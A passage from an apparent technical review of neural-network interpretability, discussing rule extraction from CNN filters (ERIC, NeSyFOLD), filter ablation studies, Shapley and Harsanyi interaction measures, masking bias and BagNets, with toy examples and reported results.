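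Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi (2020), in *ERIC*, use the L1 norm because it gave higher fidelity in early tests. Their system, also called ERIC, sets each filter's threshold at its average norm over the n training images:

θ_k = (1/n) Σ_i ‖A_i,k‖₁

where A_i,k is the map of filter k on image i. Padalkar, Wang and Gupta (2024), in *NeSyFOLD*, use the L2 norm and a threshold that also depends on how much the norm varies:

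θ_k = 0.6 · (mean norm) + 0.7 · (standard deviation)

With a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5, the threshold is 9.5. If the standard deviation is 10, it rises to 13.

Both systems use one threshold per filter for all classes, whereas VisionLogic sets a separate threshold for each class. "Inactive" therefore means that the filter's response is weaker than usual for the training images, not necessarily that the part is absent. If every training image showed a car, ERIC might classify about half of them as having no wheel.

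### A rule with an exception

Suppose the toy network with the linear head (car = 2·wheel + window − fur and dog = −wheel + 3·fur) classifies six photographs. Each filter's threshold is its average response, which is 0.45 for the wheel, 0.25 for the window and 0.4 for fur.

| Photograph | Wheel | Window | Fur | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1.0, true | 1.0, true | 0, false | Car |
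| Car with covered windows | 0.9, true | 0, false | 0, false | Car |
| Dog, close up | 0, false | 0, false | 1.0, true | Dog |
| Dog, far away | 0, false | 0, false | 0.3, false | Dog |
| Dog, even farther away | 0, false | 0, false | 0.2, false | Dog |
| Dog in front of a car | 0.8, true | 0.5, true | 0.9, true | Dog |

A rule learner looks for a statement that is true of the cars and of few other photographs. "Wheel" is true of both cars and one dog, while "not fur" is true of both cars and two dogs, so the learner starts with "wheel". It then looks at the three photographs with an active wheel filter and searches for something that sets the dog apart, which is fur. The result is

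- car if wheel, unless exception 1 applies
- exception 1 applies if fur

If all the remaining photographs count as dogs, the rule gives the network's answer for all six. It omits the window, which the network also uses.

### ERIC's rules for road scenes

ERIC learns its rules from the network's own answers rather than from the correct labels. It works as follows:

1. Record which filters in a layer are active on each training image, and which class the network chose.
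2. Grow a decision tree that predicts the class from the filters. Stop dividing a branch when the new branch would hold less than 1 percent of its parent's images.
3. Turn each path through the tree into a rule.
4. Merge rules where possible. For example, "wheel and window → car" and "wheel and no window → car" become "wheel → car".

To cover more layers, ERIC treats each filter in a layer as an outcome and learns rules that predict it from the filters in the layer below. It has no rules for hidden dense layers. In VGG-16, its rules connect the last convolutional layer directly to the classes, so they don't explain what the two hidden dense layers compute.

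Townsend and colleagues trained a separate VGG-16 for each combination of three of five road scenes. The table shows accuracy on test images, with rules from the last convolutional layer.

| Classes | Network | Rules | Number of rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desert road, driveway, forest road | 90.2% | 81.6% | 31 |
| Desert road, driveway, highway | 83.6% | 75.0% | 32 |
| Desert road, driveway, street | 93.3% | 76.1% | 34 |
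| Desert road, forest road, highway | 81.5% | 81.4% | 36 |
| Desert road, forest road, street | 94.7% | 90.3% | 25 |
| Desert road, highway, street | 86.2% | 78.7% | 36 |
| Driveway, forest road, highway | 83.0% | 81.0% | 31 |
| Driveway, forest road, street | 90.9% | 69.6% | 33 |
| Driveway, highway, street | 88.1% | 78.0% | 36 |
| Forest road, highway, street | 87.1% | 71.6% | 34 |

On average, accuracy falls from 87.9 to 78.3 percent, but the loss ranges from 0.1 to 21.3 percentage points. The rules use at most 56 of the layer's 512 filters, so a person has far fewer to inspect. Each rule set is still long to read, with 127 to 197 conditions.

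The researchers named the filters by looking at the ten images with the highest norms. One rule was "crowd and no grass → street", and another mapped grass without trees to "desert road". Some filters were hard to name, including one they called "TreesMisc". Research Outreach explains in an article on this work that two filters may also respond to concepts that look the same to a person.

When ERIC replaced more layers, from the thirteenth down to the eighth, accuracy fell and the rule set grew exponentially, even though the researchers had raised the limit for dividing a branch from 1 to 10 percent. ERIC needs rules for three classes when it replaces a single layer, but adding a second layer may also require rules for dozens of filters. Any mistake in the filter rules carries over to the rules above.

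### Rules for dense layers

Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, looked for rules in every layer, including the dense ones. They used M-of-N rules, which are true if at least M of N statements are true. For example, "at least 2 of wheel, window and no fur" expands into three pairs of conditions, six conditions in total, when written as ordinary rules. A 5-of-13 rule would expand into 6,435 conditions, so the short form can hide a lot of complexity. M-of-N rules resemble the units of a dense layer, except that every statement counts equally.

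For each unit, the researchers sorted the inputs by the size of their weights. They then tried every M-of-N rule that uses the inputs at the top of the list, with "not" before any input whose weight is negative. They chose the rule with the lowest value of

L = error + β · complexity

where the error is how often the rule disagrees with the unit, and the complexity is based on the logarithm of the number of conditions when written out. A higher β favours shorter rules. The researchers took each layer's inputs from the real network, so errors did not build up from layer to layer as they do in ERIC.

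The tested networks were small, with two convolutional layers, a hidden dense layer and an output layer. The output layer had the most compact rules. For a network that recognised handwritten digits, these rules were 98.7 percent accurate at 6 percent of the maximum complexity, and some used as few as 3 of the 128 hidden units. This accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because a rule for one of ten digits would be right about 90 percent of the time even if it never fired.

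The hidden dense layer was the hardest to describe, even with very complex rules. Odense and d'Avila Garcez suspect that many inputs are individually too weak to include in a rule but have a large effect together. Consistent with this, Wong and colleagues found that the ten largest weights per class summarize ResNet-50's head poorly.

The pattern depends on how the network learned. When the researchers first trained the lower layers to reproduce images instead of classifying them, the hidden dense layer became easier to describe with rules, but the output layer no longer had accurate rules of any length. The hidden dense layer in these networks had no ReLU, so it and the output layer together formed a linear head. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well rules would describe the hidden dense layers of VGG-16.

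Bologna and Fossati (2020), in *A Two-Step Rule-Extraction Technique for a CNN*, treat the dense layers as a separate network. They first learn rules that predict the class from single positions in the last convolutional layer's maps, then rules that relate those positions to the image. Only the first set determines the class, and the second helps people understand it. Using single positions preserves where in the image a filter responded, which a norm discards, but VGG-16 would then have 25,088 possible statements instead of 512. Boutay and Bologna (2025) base rules on patches of the image, using a second trained model to assign each patch a probability.

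### NeSyFOLD's default rules

NeSyFOLD begins with a binary table like the one in the toy example, with one row per training image and one column per filter in the last convolutional layer. A program called FOLD-SE-M learns rules with exceptions from this table. It adds conditions to a rule until the rule covers few images of other classes. It then swaps the roles of the images inside and outside the class to learn the exceptions, which can have exceptions of their own. One setting limits how many images of other classes a rule may cover before its exceptions are applied, and another sets the minimum number of images a rule must cover. To classify a new image, the program checks the rules in order and uses the first one that applies.

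NeSyFOLD also names the filters automatically. It takes the ten images with the highest norms for a filter and keeps only the regions where the filter responded. It compares these regions with labels that people drew for every pixel, and scores each concept by its share of the region. If cabinets score 0.5, doors 0.4 and drawers 0.1, and the researchers accept labels within 0.1 of the best, the filter is called "cabinets1_door1". The numbers distinguish it from other filters with the same label. Padalkar and colleagues call the score IoU, but it divides the overlap by the filter's region alone. A concept that covers much of the image, such as a wall, can therefore score well even if the filter misses most of it.

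The researchers checked each filter's name by looking at whether the named concept was visible where the filter responded. If a name included several concepts, only one had to be visible, so labels with more concepts passed more often. A filter named after both cabinets and doors could pass on an image with a door but no cabinet.

A second version of the system trains the network further with Elite BackProp, which encourages a few filters per class to respond strongly and discourages the rest. The table compares both versions with ERIC on indoor scenes and traffic signs. The numbers in brackets are the total number of conditions in the rules.

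| Classes | Network | ERIC | NeSyFOLD | NeSyFOLD with Elite BackProp | Fidelity of the last version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 rooms | 97% | 89% (52) | 92% (28) | 92% (12) | 93% |
| 3 rooms | 94% | 81% (118) | 84% (49) | 86% (16) | 87% |
| 5 rooms | 85% | 63% (171) | 64% (131) | 67% (30) | 70% |
| 10 indoor scenes | 70% | 36% (208) | 42% (131) | 44% (65) | 49% |
| 43 traffic signs | 98% | 73% (626) | 75% (418) | 85% (99) | 85% |

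NeSyFOLD improves on ERIC mainly by producing shorter rule sets. The published average fidelity is also higher, at 70 percent for ERIC and 78 and 80 percent for the two versions of NeSyFOLD, but ERIC's average leaves out two sets of road scenes for which its fidelity was unknown. On the five sets in the table, the averages are 70, 73 and 77 percent. For ten indoor scenes, even the best rules disagree with the network on about half of the images, so they can't adequately explain its answers.

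### Training filters to be on or off

Padalkar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters*, blame the loss of accuracy on thresholds that the network never saw during training. Their solution is to train the filters to be nearly binary. They assign 5 or 20 filters to each class and calculate an activity for each filter on each image:

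activity = 1 / (1 + e^−(norm − threshold))

The activity is close to 1 if the norm is far above the threshold and close to 0 if it is far below. An additional training goal, the sparsity loss, pushes it towards 1 for filters assigned to the image's class and towards 0 for all others. After training, the researchers round the activities and pass the table to FOLD-SE-M. These are averages over seven sets of images:

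| Training | Network's accuracy | Rules' accuracy | Fidelity | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite BackProp | 90% | 78% | 80% | 36 |
| Sparsity loss, filters chosen by response | 89% | 86% | 87% | 24 |
| Sparsity loss, filters chosen at random | 90% | 87% | 87% | 17 |
| Sparsity loss alone, filters chosen at random | 26% | 79% | 24% | 14 |

Filters chosen at random worked slightly better than those that already responded strongly to a class. The training evidently shapes the filters to fit their assigned roles, so the rules describe the retrained network and may reveal little about the original. The sparsity loss also trains each filter to recognise a class rather than a part. In the examples the researchers inspected, the bathroom filters did respond to toilets and sinks, but nothing in the training requires a filter to respond to only one part.

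### Does a matching rule describe the network?

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026), a survey of the field, describes systems that combine neural networks with logic as designed to "translate neural representations into explicit, executable logical rules". The usual evidence for such a translation is fidelity, meaning how often the rules give the same answer as the network. Agreement on nearly every image does not by itself show that the network follows the rules.

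High fidelity is weak evidence when the task is easy. With two room classes, the network is right on 97 percent of images and the best NeSyFOLD rules on 92 percent. Two models with these accuracies and independent errors would agree on about 89 percent of images, so most of the actual 93 percent fidelity comes from both usually being right.

The last row of the table above is the clearest evidence that rules can be accurate without reflecting the head. Trained without the usual classification goal, the network's head learned almost nothing about the classes and was right 26 percent of the time, while the rules were right 79 percent of the time using the same filters. Rules that only copied the head's answers could not have been this accurate, so FOLD-SE-M must have learned from the correct labels. Accurate rules therefore show only that the filters contain enough information to separate the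 classes.

Learning rules from the network's predictions, as ERIC does, solves only part of the problem. The rules are learned from the active filters and the predicted class, without the weights. A rule can therefore depend on a filter that the head doesn't use, if that filter always fires together with one that it does use. Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026), in *NeuroRule*, trained rules on the predictions of dense networks for medical data. The rules were sometimes more accurate than the network, especially for patients with extreme values. That is useful for diagnosis, but it means the rules and the network gave different predictions for some of those patients.

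Thresholds also cause mismatches between the rules and the network, because they discard the strength of a response. The toy network classified the earlier photograph of a dog leaning out of a car (wheel = window = 1, fur = 0.9) as a car, by 2.1 to 1.7. The rule from the six photographs classifies it as a dog, because fur is above its threshold of 0.4 and the exception applies. The rule would still give "dog" at fur = 0.41, even though the network's scores would then be 2.59 for car and 0.23 for dog.

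How much this loss of strength matters depends on the head. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *CRISP*, measured it in networks whose weights and hidden responses have only two values. Replacing each response in the last hidden layer with its sign did not change the accuracy of the network's own head, because that head uses only signs. They then used logical rules to predict the 256 signs from the pixels. With these predictions, the head's accuracy fell from 98.98 to 84.68 percent on handwritten digits and from 96.93 to 58.80 percent on Japanese characters. The rules had predicted about 84 and 74 percent of the individual signs correctly, so moderate errors in the signs can lead to large errors in classification.

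Researchers could run a similar test on ERIC and NeSyFOLD by replacing each filter's map with a typical "active" or "inactive" map and passing these to the dense layers of VGG-16. If the predictions changed often, that would mean the dense layers rely on the strength or position of activations, which the rules leave out. Ablation would test individual rules. If "crowd and no grass → street" describes the network, silencing the crowd filter should make the network less likely to predict "street", unless another rule also concludes "street". The published experiments on the two systems compare predictions only on unaltered images.

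Townsend and colleagues defend their rules against a different objection, that they don't resemble human reasoning. A person wouldn't conclude that a place is a street from seeing people and no grass, but the inference is reasonable for their network, whose only classes were desert roads, forest roads and streets. The network and the rules also misclassified three photographs in the same way. One was a forest road with people and no grass, which both classified as a street. The rule plausibly explains this error, but the example doesn't yet show that the people and the missing grass caused it. Painting out the people would be a good way to test the explanation.

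A stronger defence is to let the rules make the decision. NeSyFOLD can replace the dense layers with its rules, so the rule that fires is the reason for the combined model's answer. *Symbolic Rule Extraction from Attention Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers*, which applies FOLD-SE-M to vision transformers, describes its rule set as "not merely post-hoc" but a decision layer. It reports 5.14 percent better accuracy than the standard transformer. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) goes further with networks designed so that, under certain conditions, a logical formula represents them exactly.

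This answers the objection for the new model but does not explain the original head, and the same is true of sparse heads that replace a dense one. The effect on accuracy also varies. With the sparsity loss and randomly chosen filters, replacing the head with rules raised accuracy by 1 percentage point for two rooms but lowered it by 10 points for five rooms and 8 for ten indoor scenes.

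## Whether parts act alone or in combination

A linear head adds up the contributions of individual parts, while a rule such as "crowd and no grass → street" requires several conditions to hold at once. Researchers test which description fits a trained network better by disabling filters or covering image regions, first one at a time and then in groups.

### Removing one filter at a time

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether the filters that respond mainly to one class are also the ones a network needs most. They measured a filter's class selectivity as

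selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is its average response to its favourite class and μ_rest its average response to all others. A filter that averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else scores 0.5, and one that responds only to cats scores 1. The researchers then set each filter's whole feature map to zero and measured how much worse the network did on new images.

Selective filters were no more important than the rest. In an 11-layer network for CIFAR-10 (small images in ten classes), the rank correlation between a filter's selectivity and the damage from removing it was −0.43, so removing a more selective filter tended to do less harm. Most of this correlation came from the early layers, and the later ones showed no relationship. A 50-layer residual network trained on ImageNet gave similar results. Morcos and colleagues concluded that understanding networks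 through their most selective units may be misleading. They add that they measured selectivity for classes, not for features such as parts. A perfect wheel filter would score low because it responds to cars, buses and bicycles.

Earlier experiments measured the damage from removing filters across all classes together. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment and measured each class separately. One filter in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a waterfall filter lowered accuracy on the class "waterfall" by 50 points. For more than half of the filters in that layer, removing the filter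 lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

The overall figure barely moves because it is the average across 365 classes, each with the same number of test images. A loss of 23 points in one class lowers it by 23/365, or about 0.06 points.

Removing any filter moves a few borderline images into a different class, so the worst-hit of 365 classes will always show some damage. To control for this, Zhou and colleagues removed random mixtures of filters, one at a time, instead of individual filters. This damaged the worst-hit classes less than removing real filters did, so the specialisation isn't just a product of searching through many classes. A filter's selectivity also predicted the damage to its worst-hit class well, though it still predicted overall damage poorly. The two studies are compatible because a selective filter can matter a great deal to a few classes while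 barely affecting the average.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, removed groups of filters from a VGG-16 trained on the same kinds of place. For each class, they ranked the 512 filters in the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one hurt performance on the training images, then tested the effect of removing groups of them on new images. They measured how accurately the network distinguished the class from all the others, weighting images in and outside the class equally so that guessing scores 50 percent.

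| Filters removed | Ski resorts against the rest | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing only the top four filters, which respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees, lowered accuracy on ski resorts to 64.0 percent. Similarly, across the 365 classes, accuracy averaged 53.0 percent without a class's 20 most important filters, but fell by only 3.6 points without the other 492. A network that always answered "ski resort" would score 50 percent on this test, so a bias towards that answer can't explain the 77.7 percent. Testing circuits only on images of their own class couldn't rule out such a bias.

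The 20 filters also help the network recognize classes other than ski resorts. One class makes up 1/365 of the images, so losing it completely could lower overall accuracy by at most 0.27 points. It fell by 0.7 points, so the network must have become less accurate on other classes too, perhaps other snowy scenes.

This is good evidence that the network relies mostly on a small group of filters to recognise a class. It doesn't show whether the filters for snow and mountains each contribute separately or only in combination.

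### Why single removals can mislead

In the toy network's dense head, which needs both parts, removing either the wheel or the window from the car image costs 2. The two losses add up to 4, although the whole score is only 2. Now consider a head for which either part is enough:

h = ReLU(1 − wheel − window)

car = 1 − h

When one or both parts are present, h is 0 and the car score is 1. When neither is present, h is 1 and the score is 0. Removing either part alone from the car image therefore leaves the score unchanged, while removing both lowers it from 1 to 0. The table compares these heads with one that only adds the parts.

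| Head | Both parts | One part | Neither | Cost of removing one from the car image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum (wheel + window) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both needed | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Either enough | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who tested the last head only by removing one part at a time would conclude that the network ignores both wheels and windows. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) raises this objection to the whole debate about selective units, and suggests that reliance on single removals could explain the debate's conflicting results. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), one group got the same result as Morcos and colleagues when it removed units one at a time, but found selectivity mildly beneficial when it removed many together.

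Real networks contain redundant units. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that some units mattered for most classes, some for a few and some not at all. It attributes part of the network's robustness to several units holding the same feature. Even after losing about 80 percent of the filters in one of its most important layers, a network could recover to within 4 percentage points of its earlier accuracy.

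Training affects how many redundant filters a network has. Dropout, a common technique that switches off random units during training, encourages this redundancy. When Zhou and colleagues added it to the last convolutional layer of their AlexNet, removing a single filter did much less damage to the worst-hit classes, and far fewer filters matched a nameable concept. Batch normalisation, which rescales each filter's responses during training, also made networks depend less on single filters, both in their experiments and in those of Morcos and colleagues. A small effect from removing one filter may therefore reflect how the network was trained more than whether it uses the part that filter detects.

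*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026), a study of a language model, found that silencing single readable units hardly changed the predictions. It interprets this as redundancy and recommends removing the feature's direction instead, which removes the feature from every unit that carries it at once.

The same caution applies to single weights. In *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) removed weights one by one and ranked them by the effect on accuracy. The top tenth of this ranking overlapped with the largest tenth of the weights by at most about 25 percent, compared with 10 percent expected by chance. They conclude that size is a poor guide to importance. But removing one weight among millions rarely changes any answer, so much of the ranking may be noise, which would keep the overlap low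 even if size matters. Their test of removing weights in groups is more informative. After they removed the largest tenth of the weights and retrained the network, its accuracy stayed 10 to 20 percent below the original, and most of the lasting damage came from removing a narrow band of weights around the top 0.1 percent.

Running the test in reverse also helps. *Advanced deep architecture pruning using single filter performance* (2025) sets all the dense layer's weights to zero except those from one filter, so only that filter can affect the output. In the toy network, a wheel alone would score 0 in the head that needs both parts and 1 in the head that needs either. Together with the ordinary removal test, the reverse test distinguishes the three heads in the table.

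A network with hundreds of filters has too many possible groups of filters to test each one. In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) instead score each filter by its Shapley value, the change in the output when the filter is added to those before it, averaged over every order in which the filters could be added. They estimate this average by sampling. Removing the 30 filters with the highest values left the image network Inception-v3 with almost no accuracy on ImageNet.

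In the "either enough" head, whichever part joins first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5. Shapley values therefore detect parts that removing one part at a time misses. But in the "both needed" head, whichever part joins last adds 2, so each has a value of 1. Each part also has a value of 1 in the plain sum, so a single Shapley value per filter can't distinguish a combination from a sum.

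### A number for the combination

The Harsanyi interaction gives the combination a number of its own. John Harsanyi, an economist, introduced it in 1963 to work out what a group of players gains by cooperating, beyond what its smaller groups already gain. Let v(T) be the score when only the parts in the set T are present. The interaction of a set S is

I(S) = Σ_(T ⊆ S) (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · v(T)

where the sum covers every subset of S, including the empty set and S itself, and |S| is the number of parts in S. For two parts, this becomes

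I(wheel, window) = v(both) − v(wheel) − v(window) + v(neither)

The interaction is 2 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 2 for the head that needs both parts, 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for the head that needs either, and 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 for the plain sum. A positive interaction means that the parts contribute more to the score together than separately, and a negative one means that they partly replace each other.

*Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023) gives a rule for understanding interactions in larger sets. When a part is added to a set, the interaction of the enlarged set equals the original set's interaction with the new part present minus its interaction with the new part absent. For example, suppose a truck detector outputs 2 when a wheel, a window and a cargo bed are all present, and 0 otherwise. The wheel and window have an interaction of 2 with the bed present and 0 without it, so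 the interaction of all three is 2 − 0 = 2.

Researchers can treat filters as the parts and measure v(T) by silencing the filters outside T. Most studies instead use image regions and cover, or "mask", them.

### Can a few interactions reproduce a network?

Quanshi Zhang, whose group also developed the explanatory graph and the tree of decision modes, has argued in a series of papers that a few interactions are enough to explain a network's output. *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* made an early version of this argument and expressed the interactions as an And-Or graph. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2023) gave conditions under which the number of interactions must be small.

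Part of the argument is true of any function whatever. Adding up the interactions of a set and all its subsets gives back the score exactly:

v(S) = Σ_(T ⊆ S) I(T)

For the head that needs either part, the sum is 0 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Ten regions can be masked or visible in 2^10 = 1,024 ways, which gives 1,024 scores and 1,024 interactions. The interactions reproduce every score, but they would also do so if the scores were random numbers, so an exact match is not evidence about the network unless most of the interactions are close to zero.

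Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, tested this on VGG-16 and three residual networks, as well as on language models and a network for 3D shapes. For the image networks, they used 1,000 photographs, one from each ImageNet class, and proceeded as follows:

1. Divide an early layer's feature maps into a 5×5 grid. Each block corresponds to roughly 40×40 pixels of the image.
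2. Choose the ten blocks with the highest average response. The other 15 always stay visible.
3. Mask the ten blocks in all 1,024 combinations, replacing the responses in a masked block with fixed baseline values.
4. For each version, record the log odds of the correct class, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is its probability.
5. Fit a formula with two kinds of term. An AND term counts if all its blocks are visible, and an OR term counts if at least one is.

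The fit minimizes the total size of all the effects, Σ|I_AND| + Σ|I_OR|, while keeping every prediction within a set tolerance. The tolerance is 2 percent of the average difference between the output with all ten blocks visible and the output with all ten masked.

On average, between 10.2 and 79.1 of about 2,000 possible terms had an effect larger than the tolerance, depending on the network. With only the 100 largest terms and a constant, the formula explained 99.7 percent of the variation in the outputs.

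That is a substantial result, since 100 terms could not fit 1,024 unrelated numbers so closely. But it doesn't show that regions work in combination, because a network that merely added up its regions would be even sparser, with just ten terms, one per region. Comparing this fit with one that uses only those ten terms would show how much the pairs and larger groups add.

Other experiments in the same paper suggest that small groups are more dependable than large ones. Zhang and colleagues trained two VGG-16 networks on separate halves of a set of images and checked which interactions appeared in both with the same sign. The networks shared more than 70 percent of the effect of single regions, but only about a third of the effect of groups of six. Early in training, most of the effect came from single regions and pairs. Larger groups grew stronger as the network began to overfit, learning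 details that don't carry over to new images.

For a ResNet-50 that detects glasses, the researchers also divided 50 faces into nine named parts, such as the eyes, nose and forehead. Interactions among these parts are more meaningful than those among arbitrary blocks. The 100 most frequent interactions covered 83.0 percent of the important ones in the average face, although 100 is a fairly large share of the roughly 1,000 that nine parts allow.

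### Conditions for a short formula

Ren and colleagues base their proof on three conditions. Interactions above a certain size must be zero, the average output must rise as more regions become visible, and it must not fall too sharply when some are masked. They then prove a limit on the total effect of the interactions of each size.

A limit on the total doesn't by itself limit the number of effects. If one pair of regions adds 1 and another subtracts 1, they total 0, and thousands of pairs could cancel in this way. The bound therefore depends on how much the effects cancel, which the researchers have to measure. In the 2026 version, which replaces the three conditions with two, the total was more than a tenth of the effects' combined size for about 87 percent of images in convolutional networks. The bound is useful for those images, but it relies on a measurement as well as a proof.

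The bounds are also loose. For three language models with ten words masked, Ren and colleagues calculated limits of about 184 to 293 interactions on average, while the actual numbers were 29 to 51. On 10 to 15 percent of sentences, the average output didn't rise steadily, so the proof didn't apply. The models still used few interactions on those sentences, so the conditions evidently don't fully explain the sparsity.

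Ren and colleagues also describe cases where the approach fails. If the score depends on whether the number of visible regions is odd or even, every interaction is large. Random noise in the output is another problem, because an interaction among ten regions is calculated by adding and subtracting 1,024 scores. If each score has an independent error of 0.01, the interaction has a typical error of 0.32. Such noise could be one reason the two VGG-16 networks agreed less about larger groups.

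### The choice of vocabulary

If a network recognises the sky when at least one of ten regions is blue, a formula can describe this with a single OR term. Using only AND terms would take all 1,023 possible AND terms, each with an effect of 1 or −1, as in the two-part case with effects of 1, 1 and −1. Ren and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and the later method includes both kinds of term. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024) reports that this method produced sparser interactions than the original and that different networks shared more of them. Allowing more kinds of term and rewarding sparsity will tend to shorten the formula for any network, so the agreement between networks is more persuasive than the sparsity.

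Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, accept that a few interactions often drive a model's output, but they represent these interactions with a Fourier transform, whose terms depend on whether an odd or even number of the inputs in a set is masked. They report that an earlier algorithm based on Harsanyi interactions failed in practice because it amplified noise. Their method, which they tested mainly on language models, can handle about 1,000 inputs and reconstructed the language models' outputs up to 20 percent better than methods that score each input separately.

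The number of terms in the toy example depends on whether we use Harsanyi interactions or Fourier terms. The head that needs both parts has a single Harsanyi interaction of 2, but four Fourier terms, each of size 0.5. The odd-or-even rule has one Fourier term and a full set of Harsanyi interactions. Both versions give exactly the same scores, so we can't tell from the scores which terms the network "really" uses.

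Zhang and colleagues concede that AND and OR terms are not the only way to represent what a network does, and that their formula is not fully equivalent to the network. They reply that the same interactions recur across images and networks, whereas individual neurons don't transfer this way. This recurrence suggests that the terms reflect something stable, but networks trained on similar images could produce similar outputs, and therefore similar interactions, through different computations. The interactions are properties of the whole network rather than of particular filters, so even a perfect formula would not show which filters or dense units combine the parts.

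### Masked images are unusual images

Every measure of interaction depends on the network's predictions for images with parts removed, and a convolutional network has to process whatever pixels fill the gaps. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out squares of 16×16 pixels in ImageNet photographs. ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", apparently because of the pattern of black squares. With a quarter of the image covered, the predictions bore little resemblance to the original ones. Explanations from LIME, a popular method that scores regions by masking them, varied so much with the colour of the mask that they agreed with each other barely more than random explanations did.

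*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) makes the same criticism of masking in convolutional networks. Vision transformers avoid the problem because they can leave out patches of the image. For ResNet-50, Jain and colleagues found that the bias became much weaker after they retrained the network on images with half the patches missing. However, the explanations then apply to the retrained network, not the original.

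Zhang and colleagues mask responses in an early layer instead of blacking out pixels, so these figures don't apply directly to their method. Still, they mask up to ten of 25 blocks, or 40 percent of the grid, and a block of constant values has edges that later filters may detect. If the network responds to two adjacent masked blocks as part of a crossword, the formula will include an interaction between them and still match the network perfectly. A reasonable safeguard would be to repeat the analysis with several baselines and keep only the interactions that appear with all of them.

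*H-Sets* (2026) uses second derivatives, which measure how the effect of one input changes as another changes, to find interacting groups of image features. On ImageNet and on bird photographs, it reports sparser explanations than several earlier methods, and a faster fall in accuracy when its top-ranked regions were removed. The removal test may have the same bias. Second derivatives also need careful handling in a ReLU network, because they are zero almost everywhere. On the car image, the wheel and window have a second derivative of 0 in the head that needs both parts, although their interaction is 2.

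The choice of output can also create interactions. Suppose the car score is always 0, a wheel adds 2 to the truck score and a window adds 2 to the bus score. No class score combines the two parts. But the log odds of "car" are −log(e^truck + e^bus), which gives −0.69 with neither part, −2.13 with either one and −2.69 with both. The interaction is −2.69 + 2.13 + 2.13 − 0.69, or about 0.87, and it comes entirely from converting scores into probabilities. To study how the head combines parts, the class score is a better choice than the log odds that Zhang and colleagues used in these experiments.

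### Classifying from small patches

A different way to find out whether a task requires combinations is to build a network that can't use them. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, changed ResNet-50 so that each position in the last convolutional layer depends on only a small patch of the image. In these networks, called BagNets, each patch provides evidence for every class, and the network averages the evidence over all patches:

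s_c = b_c + (1/N) Σ_p w_c · f(p)

Here f(p) is the list of filter responses to patch p, w_c holds the weights of class c, b_c is its bias and N is the number of patches. ResNet-50's ordinary head computes the same sum, but in this network f(p) can't contain information from outside p. If a wheel and a window are too far apart to fit in one patch, the network can add their evidence but can't check that both are present or that the window is above the wheel.

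With patches of 33×33 pixels, about 2 percent of a standard 224×224 image, the network's five best guesses included the right class 87.6 percent of the time. This is close to the 88.6 percent that the VGG network reached in the early tests of average pooling. Patches of 17×17 pixels were enough to match AlexNet. Many ImageNet classes can evidently be recognised from small details without knowing how the details fit together, although allowing five guesses makes the test lenient.

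This alone doesn't show what ordinary networks do, since they might use the arrangement of parts even if they could classify images without it. Brendel and Bethge therefore compared BagNets with VGG-16, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-169. They found that the networks were sensitive to similar features, made similar errors and showed similar interactions between parts of the image. They concluded that the progress since older methods, which also counted local features, came mostly from better fine-tuning rather than a different strategy.

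The comparison makes it plausible that these networks mostly add up local evidence, but networks that work differently can behave alike, for example by failing on the same images because those images are hard. The weights of InceptionV1's car detector favour windows above wheels, which shows that ordinary networks can represent how parts are arranged. Both findings can hold if the arrangement matters mainly over short distances or for a minority of decisions.

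### Texture, local shape and position

BagNets appeared during a debate about texture. In 2018 Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested networks on images in which they had replaced the textures but kept the objects' shapes. As *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025) recounts, they concluded that ordinary convolutional networks rely strongly on texture, whereas people rely mainly on overall shape. Training on such images made the networks use shape more and perform better on damaged images.

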